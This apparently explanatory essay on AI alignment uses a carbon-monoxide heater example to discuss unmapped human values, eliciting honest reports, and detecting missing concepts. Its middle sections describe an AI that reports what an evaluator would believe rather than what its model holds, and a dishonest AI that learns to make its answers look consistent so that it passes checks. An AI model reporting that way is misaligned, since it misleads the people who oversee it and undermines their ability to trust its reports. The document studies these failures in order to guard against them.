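The objection is correct if the person values only mapped variables and the AI reports those variables accurately. Two states with the same mapped values are then equally good to that person, so the AI can score them correctly from the translated result alone. If the person also values something unmapped, two states can get the same score even though the person prefers one of them.

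In the version of the house with a flue into the neighbour's flat, suppose the person values the neighbour's health as much as the occupant's, but the map covers only the occupant. The AI's score is then the occupant's health minus the cost, but the person's full valuation also adds the neighbour's health.

| Heater setting | Occupant well | Neighbour well | Cost | AI's score | Person's full valuation |
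|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump only | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Burner only | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The AI lights the burner to save 0.1, although the person would much prefer the pump. This happens even though do(H = 1) is well-defined in this house. In the original house, do(H = 1) was ill-defined, but scoring outcomes still worked. So an ill-defined intervention and an unmapped value can each occur without the other.

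A mapped variable can also stand in for an unmapped one until the AI gains new abilities. Suppose the person in the original house cares about clean air for reasons beyond the occupant's health, perhaps because they have a cat. As long as the AI controls only the heaters, any carbon monoxide makes the occupant unwell, so scoring the AI on Y also protects the cat. But if the AI can also give the occupant a cheap oxygen supply, it can light the burner and keep Y at 1 while the carbon monoxide harms the cat.

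### Leaving hard questions to later people

Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to act on values that people can't yet express. They hope an AI will only have to answer unambiguous questions, such as whether people are alive and healthy, because people can leave harder questions to their future selves.

In their rough proposal, a person compares the future versions of themselves that different actions would produce, and picks the one they would most trust to make decisions. For example, they might prefer a version who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. That version picks another, and so on. The AI then takes the action it predicts the last version in the chain would like best.

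This could protect the neighbour. The person's map doesn't include the neighbour today, but somebody later in the chain might learn about the poisoning and object. The AI could take that predicted objection into account before lighting the burner. This works only if somebody in the chain would find out and the AI can predict their reaction.

Christiano and colleagues also consider influences that nobody in the chain would notice. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips shows somebody a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person devotes their life to making paperclips, though nothing in between looked wrong. As a defence, they propose comparing many futures that would have looked equally good in advance. In nearly all of them, the person doesn't care about paperclips, so a future in which they do is suspicious.

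An unusual outcome isn't always bad. If people slowly lost their minds in every atmosphere except the normal one, a future in which they stayed sane would be the exception. Christiano and colleagues therefore want the AI to give extra weight to conditions like the ones people are used to.

### Getting honest answers about outcomes

Scoring outcomes also requires the AI to report the mapped variables accurately. Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI might answer a person's questions. A direct translator looks up the answer in the AI's own model and puts it into the person's terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the available observations.

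Suppose the person can see the occupant only through a camera. Someone unconscious from carbon monoxide may look asleep, so the human simulator would report that the occupant is warm and well. The burner would then get a high score even though the AI's own model has Y = 0.

It's hard to train an AI to be a direct translator, which reports what its own model represents, rather than a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. Penalising complexity might help, because a human simulator has to reproduce a person's whole way of reasoning. But Christiano and colleagues point out that if the AI's model is large enough, translating it could be more complicated than imitating a person.

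In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved two theorems about this problem. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that is most probable under the AI's model. During training, an evaluator rewards the AI for answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

Their first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes that the AI can learn to predict. Carbon monoxide has no smell, so an evaluator who checks for it by sniffing the air would always reward the answer "no". An AI that gets the highest possible reward would then say "no" even when C = 1 in its own model. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best policy depends on how likely different situations are and the AI's answer doesn't affect its reward through anything else in the environment.

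The second theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose the evaluator checks whether the burner is lit, and no training house has any other source of carbon monoxide. A policy of reporting whether the gas is present then gets the same reward as a policy of reporting what the evaluator will think. If somebody later leaves a car engine running in the garage, the first policy reports that there is gas and the second reports that there is none. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the second policy if it doesn't favor any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others.

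The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption of indifference. The theorem shows that an AI trained in this way may be dishonest, not that it will be. It also leaves open the possibility that somebody will find a working method that looks inside the AI and favours honest reporting.

### Questions about variables that match nothing

Friedl and colleagues assume a shared set of variables and restrict their definition to questions about the values of those variables. In discussing the limitations, they ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in one's own model.

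Christiano and colleagues had discussed a similar case, in which people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains only viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, they would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because something real produced the pattern that people use the word to explain. If somebody had poisoned all ten guests, the AI should say that it was not. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy and regard the right answer as a philosophical question.

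Carbon monoxide is an easier case because the AI's model has a variable for it, C. The honest answer to "is there carbon monoxide in the house?" is the most probable value of C. Only the connection between the person's question and C is missing.

The question "What will happen to the occupant if the house is heated?" has no single honest answer until somebody specifies how to heat the house, even though both concepts in it are mapped. Friedl and colleagues' definition doesn't cover this case, because the question is about an intervention, not a current value. The AI could say that the answer depends on the heater, but not in the person's terms if the map doesn't distinguish between heaters.

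The AI could also attribute the difference to chance. Christiano and colleagues accept this answer in some cases. They allow the AI to call Bob's choice random when tiny machines in his brain make him say "7" after somebody asks for a random number, because people wouldn't expect any further explanation. By the same standard, "bad luck" is an acceptable explanation of carbon monoxide's effects for somebody who has never heard of the gas. The person in the house has heard of it, so the answer leaves out something they could have understood.

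### Matched variables can still disagree

Matching every concept wouldn't be enough by itself. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) study when a person can apply the names of their concepts to a machine's variables. They imagine the person turning a knob to change one concept and watching which machine variable responds. In the simplest case, the concepts and variables are aligned if each variable responds to only one concept and always moves in the same direction when that concept increases.

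In one example, a person and a machine each have a variable for the temperature of a metal object and another for its colour. The two temperature variables are aligned, and so are the two colour variables. Heating the metal changes its colour in the person's model, but temperature and colour have no causal link in the machine's model. If the person raises the temperature in their own model and translates the result into the machine's, the machine's colour variable should change, but if somebody sets the machine's temperature variable directly, its colour variable stays the same.

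Here each human intervention corresponds to one machine intervention, but the two models predict different effects. Correcting one model's equations would fix that difference, but not the failure in the house.

Marconato and colleagues also argue that a person and a machine need to align only the concepts they exchange. If a machine explains why it classified an apple as ripe, only the concepts in its explanation have to match the person's. This is reasonable for explanations but not for instructions. A person can ask for a heated house without mentioning carbon monoxide, but the result still depends on it. For instructions and predictions, the map also has to cover any concept that makes implementations differ in ways the person cares about.

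### Using conflicts to find missing concepts

An ill-defined intervention can serve as a warning. If two implementations lead to different mapped outcomes in the same context, the difference must come from something the map doesn't return. A mapped concept is too coarse, another concept is missing, or both, as in the house.

To find the source of the conflict, researchers can hold one variable in the AI's model fixed and see whether the conflict disappears. In the house example, holding C at either value removes the conflict, so the heaters must give different results because they affect C differently.

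This locates the variable but doesn't show what people call it. To find out, researchers could use the knob test from Marconato and colleagues, in which they would release carbon monoxide in a test room and see which variable responds. Marconato and colleagues estimate that one such test per concept is enough for aligned yes-or-no concepts. Without alignment, matching n concepts could take up to 2ⁿ labelled examples, so 20 concepts could take about a million examples instead of 20.

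The method assumes that the AI's model contains a suitable variable. *Natural Latents* (2025), which studies when one agent's concepts can be translated reliably into another's, offers some support for this assumption, citing evidence that neural networks contain many concepts that people recognise. If the missing concept is a common cause of two mapped ones, the search by Massidda and colleagues may also help, at least in linear models.

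### When agreement proves little

Agreement between implementations is much weaker evidence than a conflict. A tester who compares the burner alone with both heaters together finds the occupant unwell each time and sees no conflict. The three heater settings form three pairs, so testing one pair at random misses the problem a third of the time. In the version with a sealed burner, no comparison of heater settings would reveal that carbon monoxide matters, because none of the settings produces any. More testing also doesn't help if the missing concept affects only unmapped outcomes, as when the flue leads next door.

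The test can also lose its value if an AI learns to pass it. Christiano and colleagues consider a related check that looks for inconsistencies between an AI's answers in different situations. For example, an AI might report obvious tampering with a camera but not hidden tampering in a nearly identical case. Penalising such inconsistencies might expose a human simulator, but they warn that a dishonest AI could learn to make its answers look consistent.

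### Looking for missing concepts in correlations

Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, tested a way to detect missing concepts without intervening on them. They imagine somebody who thinks the Earth is flat, navigates by distance from the North and South Poles, and expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deeper underground shortens both at once. They call a missing concept "frustrating" if, like depth, it disrupts the expected relationship.

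Under the criterion, a missing concept is frustrating if the product of the signs of its relationships with two known concepts differs from the sign of the relationship between those two concepts.

We can use covariance to apply the same idea to the house. Covariance is positive when two variables tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

| Pair | Original house | Flue leads next door |
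|---|---|---|
| Heated, occupant well | +0.16 | +0.24 |
| Heated, carbon monoxide | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Occupant well, carbon monoxide | −0.08 | +0.08 |

In the original house, carbon monoxide is frustrating because heating is positively associated with both being well and carbon monoxide, while carbon monoxide is negatively associated with being well. When the flue leads next door, all three associations are positive, so the criterion does not detect the danger to the neighbour.

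Parisini and colleagues use a more elaborate measure, which compares directions inside a neural network and gives more weight to those that affect the network's predictions. In 600 simulated datasets, the measure was higher when a missing concept conflicted with the known ones than when it reinforced them or was independent of them.

The researchers also tried the measure on two real tasks, detecting sarcastic headlines and telling gulls from terns. In the first, the known concepts were positive and negative sentiment, and the missing one was the sentiment's intensity. In both tasks, the measure fell when the researchers added the missing concept, though the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Because they chose missing concepts they knew were frustrating, the experiments show that the measure can respond to a known gap, but not how often it would find an unknown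 one.
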